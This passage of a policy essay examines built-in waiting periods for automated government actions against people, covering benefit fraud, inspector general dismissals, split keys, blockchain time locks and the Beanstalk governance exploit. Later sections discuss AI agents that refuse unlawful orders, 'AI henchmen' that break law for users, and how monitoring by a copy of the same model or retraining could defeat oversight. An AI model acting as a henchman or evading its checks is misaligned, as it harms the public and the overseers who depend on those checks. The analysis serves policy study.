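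Haste also made fraud easier. GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding* lists the need to respond quickly as one reason the risk of fraud rose. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of unemployment benefits paid. The Labor Department thinks the estimate is too high.

States had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent overpayments by May 2023, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). That is about 1% of GAO's estimate of the fraud, so payments to fraudsters were close to irreversible in practice.

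A rule that delayed every irreversible act might therefore have held up the payments. For each dollar of fraud, it would have delayed roughly six to eight dollars in legitimate payments, at a time when people had lost their wages. It would have been better to pay the first few weeks immediately and check claims before paying more. That would have capped the loss on each false claim without leaving honest claimants with nothing.

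### When people know what is coming

A public waiting period also warns people who have something to hide. They can move money abroad, destroy documents or submit a claim before the rules change. Stanford RegLab made this point about a draft federal policy that would have had agencies consult the groups their AI affected. For enforcement tools, it said, this would mean the IRS consulting tax cheats.

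When people know the date a rule will change, they rush to act before it. In April 2005 Congress made it harder for Americans to clear their debts through bankruptcy, and most of the changes took effect that October. More than two million bankruptcy cases began in 2005, up from about 1.6 million the year before. In 2006 there were about 600,000. Many people had evidently filed early to avoid the new rules, which was legal but partly defeated the law's purpose.

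Governments rush too. *This week in ridiculous regulations* (2025), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, counted 143 final rules in the last full week of the Biden administration, up from 62 the week before. Two weeks are too few to prove much, but the increase is consistent with agencies hurrying to finish rules before the administration ended.

For benefits, the main cost of delay is that people who are not entitled to the money keep receiving it. Suppose software flags 140,000 people who each draw $30 a day, and the agency must wait 14 days before stopping their payments. If 10% of the flags are wrong, the agency pays about $53 million during the wait to 126,000 people who should not get it, or $3,780 for each of the 14,000 entitled people the wait protects.

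If 85% of the flags are wrong, as in Michigan's computer-only findings, the cost falls to about $74 for each person protected. Both figures hold only if review catches every mistake during the wait, and they double if it catches half. An agency can't know what a wait would cost without measuring its error rate, but once it has, it can make a serious case for a short one.

### Who bears the delay

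A waiting period can protect one person and harm another. Making an agency wait before it suspends a care home's licence protects the owner from a mistaken suspension, but it leaves residents at risk for longer if the home is dangerous.

Delay also keeps the last government's policies in place, including those that voters elected a new government to stop. The Trump administration makes this complaint about regulations it considers unlawful. Under a Clinton-era order, the White House could take up to 90 days to review a significant rule. In October 2025 it cut the maximum to 28 days for some repeals and 14 days for rules it deems "facially unlawful", according to The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025). The article predicts that analysis and accountability will suffer.

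The complaint has some force, because an unlawful practice can hurt people every day it continues. But it applies much less to acts against individuals. If a new Australian government had wanted to end Robodebt, a waiting period for adverse acts would not have delayed it, because cancelling a debt does not harm the person who owes it. The wait would matter when ending a practice takes something away from people, such as a permit or grant that the previous government should not have given them.

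During Trump's first term, Bagley acknowledged that it was an awkward time to argue for fewer constraints. "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not," he wrote. Trump's return to office weakens the argument a little, because it shows how soon a government can inherit powers that its opponents freed from constraints. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, answers critics of procedure by arguing that, when well designed, it improves policy and checks autocracy. It cites the administration's cancellation of Esmeralda 7, a solar project that could have powered nearly two million homes.

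### Blanket safeguards for AI

RegLab commented on a November 2023 draft of federal AI policy. The draft required extra safeguards, including public consultation and a way to opt out, for AI whose output served as "a basis" for decisions about government benefits or services. Read literally, this could cover campsite permits or the price of posting a parcel. RegLab thought it absurd that the Postal Service, which has used machines to read digits since 1965, might have to let people opt out before they send a letter.

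Blocking automated tools does harm. The Internal Revenue Service still had staff typing in figures from paper tax returns, which led to a backlog of 10.2 million returns. RegLab cites a 44% error rate in human decisions about eligibility for food assistance, so a rule that delays better software may prolong a worse process.

The draft let officials exempt particular systems, but RegLab doubted that they would. Officials may be blamed if they grant an exemption and something goes wrong, but they are unlikely to be blamed for following the rule. RegLab recommended limiting the safeguards to AI that is "the principal basis" for a decision. The current policy, M-25-21, uses similar wording.

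*The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024) adds that wealthy and well-organised parties use accountability rules more easily than poor ones do. It also argues that critics focus too much on the MiDAS scandal and should study a wider range of government systems. That is fair as a warning against judging all automation by its worst case, but a safeguard against rare disasters still has to be designed with those disasters in mind.

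A waiting period would avoid most of RegLab's objections if it applied only when software acts against someone. Digit recognition and tools that find documents for judges could then run without delay. But RegLab also doubts that individual notices and appeals can correct systematic errors. It would rather compare decisions made with AI against a representative set made without AI. An agency could make a waiting period more useful by running this comparison during it.

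### Could AI oversight replace waiting?

Caputo thinks that AI could make much slow procedure unnecessary. Courts and legislators rarely understand technical decisions well enough to judge them, so they check whether the agency followed the right steps. Each failure adds more steps. If AI made the decisions themselves cheap to examine, overseers could rely less on procedure. The proposal works roughly like this:

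1. The agency documents and tests each AI system, and an independent body verifies that it has met the audit standards.
2. If an update materially changes the results, the reasoning or the groups affected, the agency gives notice and explains the expected effects. A large change in the share of claims refused would count.
3. A second AI system examines every decision, and humans look at the cases it finds suspicious.
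4. In court, an agency that has met the standards benefits from a presumption that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger can still win by showing a specific flaw.

Caputo regards the third step as more speculative than the rest, but it is appealing because most decisions now get no outside review. A second system might check 140,000 payment stops before any took effect, and the delay could be an hour instead of two weeks.

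Caputo also says the idea would be proved wrong if the cost of oversight grew as fast as the complexity of the systems it covers. The audits would then become one more layer of procedure. Spreading an audit over more cases makes each check cheaper, but that alone is not enough, because a more complex system may need a much more expensive audit.

The harder problem is deciding who supplies the overseer. Suppose 2% of the 140,000 decisions, or 2,800, are wrong. A checker that misses one mistake in ten lets 280 through. But if the agency checks its software with a copy of the same model, the copy may misread the same files in the same way. If the copy misses nine in ten, 2,520 mistakes get through, and the agency can still show a judge an audit report.

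Caputo recognises that auditors inside an agency may share the blind spots of the team they review, that agencies could slant the explanations their chatbots give, and that vendors may resist inspection. The article therefore recommends combining internal units, GAO, inspectors general and a central review office, possibly within the president's budget office. Most of these answer to the president, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to protect the leaders of a new audit agency from dismissal. GAO is the best placed of them, but it would need its own model, its own test cases and direct access to the logs, because it couldn't detect omissions if it saw only what the agency sent.

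Even a fully independent AI auditor could replace only part of a waiting period. It could find misread files and wrong sums within an hour. It could also warn that an order looked unlawful, but only a court can block the order, and courts need days or weeks. An audit that tested Robodebt's software against its instructions would have found no error, because the software averaged incomes as officials had asked.

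### Limiting delay to irreversible acts against people

| Cost | If every automated act must wait | If only irreversible acts against people must wait |
|---|---|---|
| Late benefits and emergency aid | Severe | None directly |
| Stalled low-risk tools | Severe | Small |
| Slower rulemaking | Small, if the wait is short and fixed | None, if rules are exempt |
| Money paid to people who are not entitled to it | Large | Still large if stopping a benefit counts as irreversible |
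| Warning to wrongdoers | Large | Smaller, but still serious |
| Continued danger to third parties | Large | Remains for acts such as closing a dangerous care home |

The words "against people" are as important as "irreversible". A rule covering all irreversible actions would delay emergency payments, because the government can rarely recover money paid to fraudsters. Limiting the rule to actions against people avoids most of the harm to those waiting for help.

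Some indirect drawbacks remain. If staff have to check a sample of pending stops, they have less time for new claims, so an applicant may still wait longer. Agencies and claimants will also argue, sometimes in court, over which acts are irreversible.

The drawbacks in the last three rows are harder to avoid. Private applications to a judge and narrow emergency powers can reduce them, but each exception also gives an agency a way around the wait. A legislature that wants the protection has to accept that some guilty people will use the extra days to their advantage.

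## Can a built-in delay bind the executive that runs the system?

An administration that can switch off the delay doesn't need an exception to it. Its own staff run the software, so someone with enough access can shorten or remove the waiting period. A law can forbid this, but the executive enforces most laws. In January 2025, President Trump ignored a 30-day wait that Congress had written specifically to restrain presidents.

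### The inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste and wrongdoing in their own agencies. The president may remove one, but must send both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand (Congressional Research Service (2025)). Congress began requiring detailed reasons in 2022 because Trump had dismissed inspectors in his first term with little explanation. It also anticipated that a president might put an inspector on leave for the 30 days. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress’s Anti-Removal Power in Action*, the 2022 law forbids this unless the president determines that the inspector poses a threat in the workplace and explains why to Congress.

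On January 24, 2025, about 17 inspectors general received identical two-sentence emails dismissing them for "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued on February 12, 11 days before a 30-day notice sent to Congress on the day of the emails would have expired. Judge Ana Reyes, who also heard Akshar Patel's case, refused emergency relief on February 14 and gave a full ruling on September 24, eight months after the dismissals.

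Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate anyone. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) and Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* report the reasoning:

1. A court can order reinstatement by injunction only if the plaintiffs show irreparable harm.
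2. The president could lawfully have removed the inspectors after 30 days' notice, so the breach cost them 30 days in office.
3. Being unable to work for 30 days is not irreparable harm.
4. If the court reinstated them, Trump could send the notice and remove them again a month later.

The same reasoning could defeat almost any waiting period, since on this view a person denied a 30-day wait has lost only 30 days. It is also based on the harm to the inspectors, although the notice was meant for Congress, which lost its chance to object before the offices changed hands. Republican Senator Grassley and Democratic Senator Durbin wrote to Trump asking for the missing notice and reasons. They had received no reply by the time of the ruling, according to CBS News, and Trump had meanwhile nominated new inspectors for five of the agencies.

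Reyes postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The inspectors had not appealed by late July 2026, when both sides were preparing to ask for a final judgment.

### Penalties for acting early

A waiting-period law could avoid this outcome by stating what follows from a breach, for example that the early act is invalid. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, won a similar remedy after the Justice Department dismissed her by email on July 16, 2025, without the notice and chance to answer that tenured staff normally get. Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, granted retroactive reinstatement and back pay up to December 20, 2025, when she had apparently started another job.

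But the ruling came 15 months after the dismissal. Even when a dismissal is invalid because it came too early, the agency controls the building passes and the payroll, so the person stays out of work and unpaid until the agency complies.

Congress could also make officials personally liable for releasing an automated act before the waiting period ends. An official who certifies an illegal federal payment may already have to repay it personally, and can ask GAO for a decision beforehand if in doubt. A similar rule for early releases would need a named human to sign each one, because an AI agent can't be held financially liable.

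O'Keefe and colleagues point out that human subordinates have reasons to resist an unlawful order. The law protects them from punishment for refusing, and a later administration may prosecute them if they obey. But the sitting president directs the Justice Department and can pardon federal crimes, which weakens the threat of prosecution. Lawsuits for damages often fail because officials have immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether Congress should give people a right to damages when the government uses AI to violate their rights, and whether immunity rules should change.

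A court can hold people who disobey its orders in contempt and fine or jail them. This doesn't help when an agency ignores a statutory waiting period, because no court has yet ordered it to wait. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor, reported in 2018 that judges had sometimes held federal agencies in contempt but that higher courts almost always blocked fines or imprisonment. The marshals who would make an arrest also work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch.

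Even so, officials often obey court orders without any such threat. In July 2026 the government agreed to keep complying with an injunction that protected staffing at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to the *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay* (2026). It had a new layoff plan but had first asked the court to change the injunction.

Finally, Congress could attach conditions to funding. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, suggests that an AI model built to advise the president should get no funds unless it preserves its prompts, outputs and logs. Congress could likewise refuse to fund any system that can act against people without an enforced wait. A president would find it hard to veto such a condition in a budget law, because the veto would also block the rest of the budget. But the executive spends the money and reports on its own compliance,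 and the pocket rescission showed how it can get around Congress on spending.

A legislature would have to act because, as DiNapoli notes, most existing limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. M-25-21 is one of these. A waiting period added to it would bind agencies only as long as the president wanted.

Procurement conditions would require the supplier to deliver software with the delay built in. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far Congress can go with such conditions and how anyone could be sure that a system has no hidden way around its limits. A supplier that refuses to remove a safeguard may lose business. In August 2026 a judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, and wrote that invoking national security did not entitle the government to retaliate against critics (Ahmadi 2026,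 *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). If a model's weights are freely available, the supplier cannot control how the government uses the model. Rozenshtein observes that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama.

### May Congress slow the president down?

The administration defended the inspectors' dismissals partly by arguing that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove them. Goldsmith (2025), a law professor who once led the Justice Department office that gives the executive legal advice, thought this argument was probably right. Reyes did not decide the question, but described the precedents that limit removals as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice".

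On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the most important of these protections in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming any of the grounds the law required, such as neglect of duty. The Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who remains accountable only if "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him".

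It is unclear how far *Slaughter* extends. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to leave in place an injunction that prevents Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while the case continues (Ballotpedia). It treated the central bank as a historical exception. *Slaughter* also did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under the heads of departments. Goldsmith thinks inspectors general are probably inferior officers.

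Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The government cited the Court's recent removal decisions in opposing Comey's challenge, arguing that Congress could not regulate the removal of federal prosecutors at all. Furman rejected this argument because nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers. Another judge has since allowed an immigration judge to challenge a similar dismissal (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Higher courts may still disagree with both rulings.

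A waiting period before software stops a benefit is much easier to defend constitutionally than one before the president removes an official. The first regulates how an agency treats the public and leaves the president free to choose who runs the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, as Congress did in the Administrative Procedure Act. A waiting period would be most open to legal challenge where the Constitution gives powers directly to the president, such as command of the armed forces.

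### Split keys

Since penalties come late, engineers could try to make an early act impossible. With a split key, no single office can release an act before its date. Suppose the payment system accepts an early release only with a secret code, and any two of three people can reconstruct it. If the code is 7, the designer can hide it in the line

*y* = 7 + 3*x*

and give each holder one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A holder with only one point can draw any number of lines through it and can't tell which is right. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing.

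If each holder would wrongly approve a release one time in ten, and they decide independently, the chance that at least two approve is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

But if all three answer to the same person, they may approve together. The choice of holders therefore matters more than the mathematics:

- Officials in the same agency can stop a careless or rogue colleague, but their boss can order all of them to approve.
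- After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss members of an independent board at will. However, an empty seat can't approve anything. If the law requires a minimum number of members and bars temporary replacements, dismissing those who refuse would keep the system locked until the Senate confirmed successors.
- GAO is independent of the president, but in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that its head may not carry out the law, because only Congress can remove that official. GAO can keep a log, but it probably can't hold a key that decides when an agency may act.
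- A judge could hold a key and use it as judges now approve search warrants. This would be too slow for 140,000 separate decisions, but early releases should be rare.

Goldsmith argues that Congress has more power over who fills a vacancy temporarily than over whom the president dismisses, which supports restricting temporary replacements. The 2022 law lets the president fill an inspector general's post temporarily only from among existing inspectors and senior staff in their offices. Trump still replaced three acting inspectors while following this rule. One of them, René Rocque at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. A smaller pool of candidates makes it harder, but not impossible, to find a compliant one.

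### Time locks

Some blockchain projects enforce waiting periods in code. These projects hold their users' money in programs that many independent computers run, and users vote on changes. In a common design, which the lending service Compound helped to popularise, an approved change passes through a time lock:

1. **Queue.** The exact command goes on a public list with the earliest time at which anyone may run it.
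2. **Wait.** The program rejects the command until then. Users can read it and withdraw their money if they object.
3. **Execute or cancel.** An authorised account can cancel the command while it is waiting, or run it once the time has come. If nobody runs it within a further period, it expires.

The lock also applies to its own settings, so someone who wants to cut a 30-day delay to one day has to queue that change and wait 30 days.

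The theft from Beanstalk in April 2022 shows how an emergency route can defeat a built-in delay. Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, and people who deposited money in the project could vote on changes. To allow urgent repairs, its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal just one day after it was submitted.

The attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds and another to donate money to Ukraine. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. Depositing this money gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker then approved the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

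The one-day wait failed partly because nobody recognised the threat in time. It also came before the vote, so once the attacker had the votes, nothing delayed the theft. A government time lock should therefore start only after the final approval, and its emergency route should allow only reversible actions. An official could use it to block a hacked account, but not to delete it.

Government software is also easier to tamper with than a blockchain program, which runs on thousands of strangers' computers and can't be secretly changed unless its designers gave someone that power. An agency's administrator may be able to change the server's clock, install a version without the lock or send the command by another route. Putting the lock in the Treasury's payment system would take it out of the benefits agency's control, but the Treasury and the agency both answer to the president.

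Another limit is that a lock can only block commands. An agency that can't send an early order to stop 140,000 benefits could get much the same result by not running the payment program.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The AI agent itself could instead enforce the delay. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law out of loyalty to the user. A law-following agent would refuse an order to stop benefits before the waiting period had ended.

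The case of the inspectors general shows how difficult this would be. If an agent had received an order on January 24, 2025, to close the inspectors' accounts, it should have refused because the statute required 30 days' notice. But if Goldsmith was right about the Constitution, the requirement was void and the order was lawful.

Somebody has to decide which reading of the law the agent follows. If it follows the executive's lawyers, the president can change its behaviour by obtaining a new legal opinion. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Justice Department's legal office needs reform to prevent biased opinions from approving harmful uses. If the agent relies on its own reading, the company that trained it has in effect settled a constitutional dispute. Rozenshtein supports exploring law-following AI but warns that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

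A cautious default would avoid some of this. When lawyers dispute the validity of a waiting period set by statute, the agent could wait until it ends unless a court allows it to act sooner. In the inspectors' case, this would have delayed the dismissals by a month at most. The same default could be dangerous in a military system, where the delay might lead to deaths.

A narrower goal is to make the system obey court orders automatically. A court could issue a digitally signed instruction to suspend order 417, and the payment system could check the signature and stop. This would close the gap between a ruling and compliance, and a forged order would fail the check. This method suits simple commands to stop, but an order to reinstate everyone whom an agency dismissed "without a genuine performance review" would still need someone to examine the files. The government must also be able to appeal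 before the software does anything it can't reverse.

All of these designs depend on who controls the model. An administration that dislikes its refusals can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a short script that stops payments without checking the law. Independent testers could examine the model before use. The agency could also give outsiders a fingerprint of the approved version, as it might for an audit log, which would let them detect a substitution but not prevent it.

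### If the executive is determined

Rozenshtein is pessimistic about legal limits. The president can veto them, read them narrowly or ignore them, and may use secrecy to hide what the systems do. Agencies can also gain influence over the bodies that oversee them. Days after the inspectors' dismissals, Goldsmith concluded that legal devices could not protect them from an aggressive president unless Congress pushed back, which seemed doubtful. Events have mostly supported this view. A president who controls the agencies, and whose party will not resist, could get past every device described here.

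Most breaches are much less determined, though. A time lock would prevent careless mistakes, such as many of the premature effective dates for major rules in the Biden years. It would also stop a junior official acting in haste or an outsider with a stolen password.

A fixed delay also makes a deliberate breach easy to prove. Comey alleged that the administration had dismissed her because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, was a longtime opponent of Trump. Proving that motive could have taken a long trial. The missing notice was beyond dispute, so Furman could rule on the written pleadings alone. Similarly, a log entry showing that someone released order 417 on June 3 instead of June 15 would give a court clear evidence on the first day of a case. If the system also alerted the court at once, a judge might be able to stop the remaining payments from being cut off.

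A clear date also helps officials inside the agency. An administrator may not know whether a mass benefit cut is lawful, but will know that it is unlawful to change the clock to get around a statute, and can refuse for that reason. This protection disappears if the agency lets an obedient AI agent administer the lock. The law should therefore allow only named employees to change the lock's settings, and should protect them from dismissal if they refuse to make an unlawful change.
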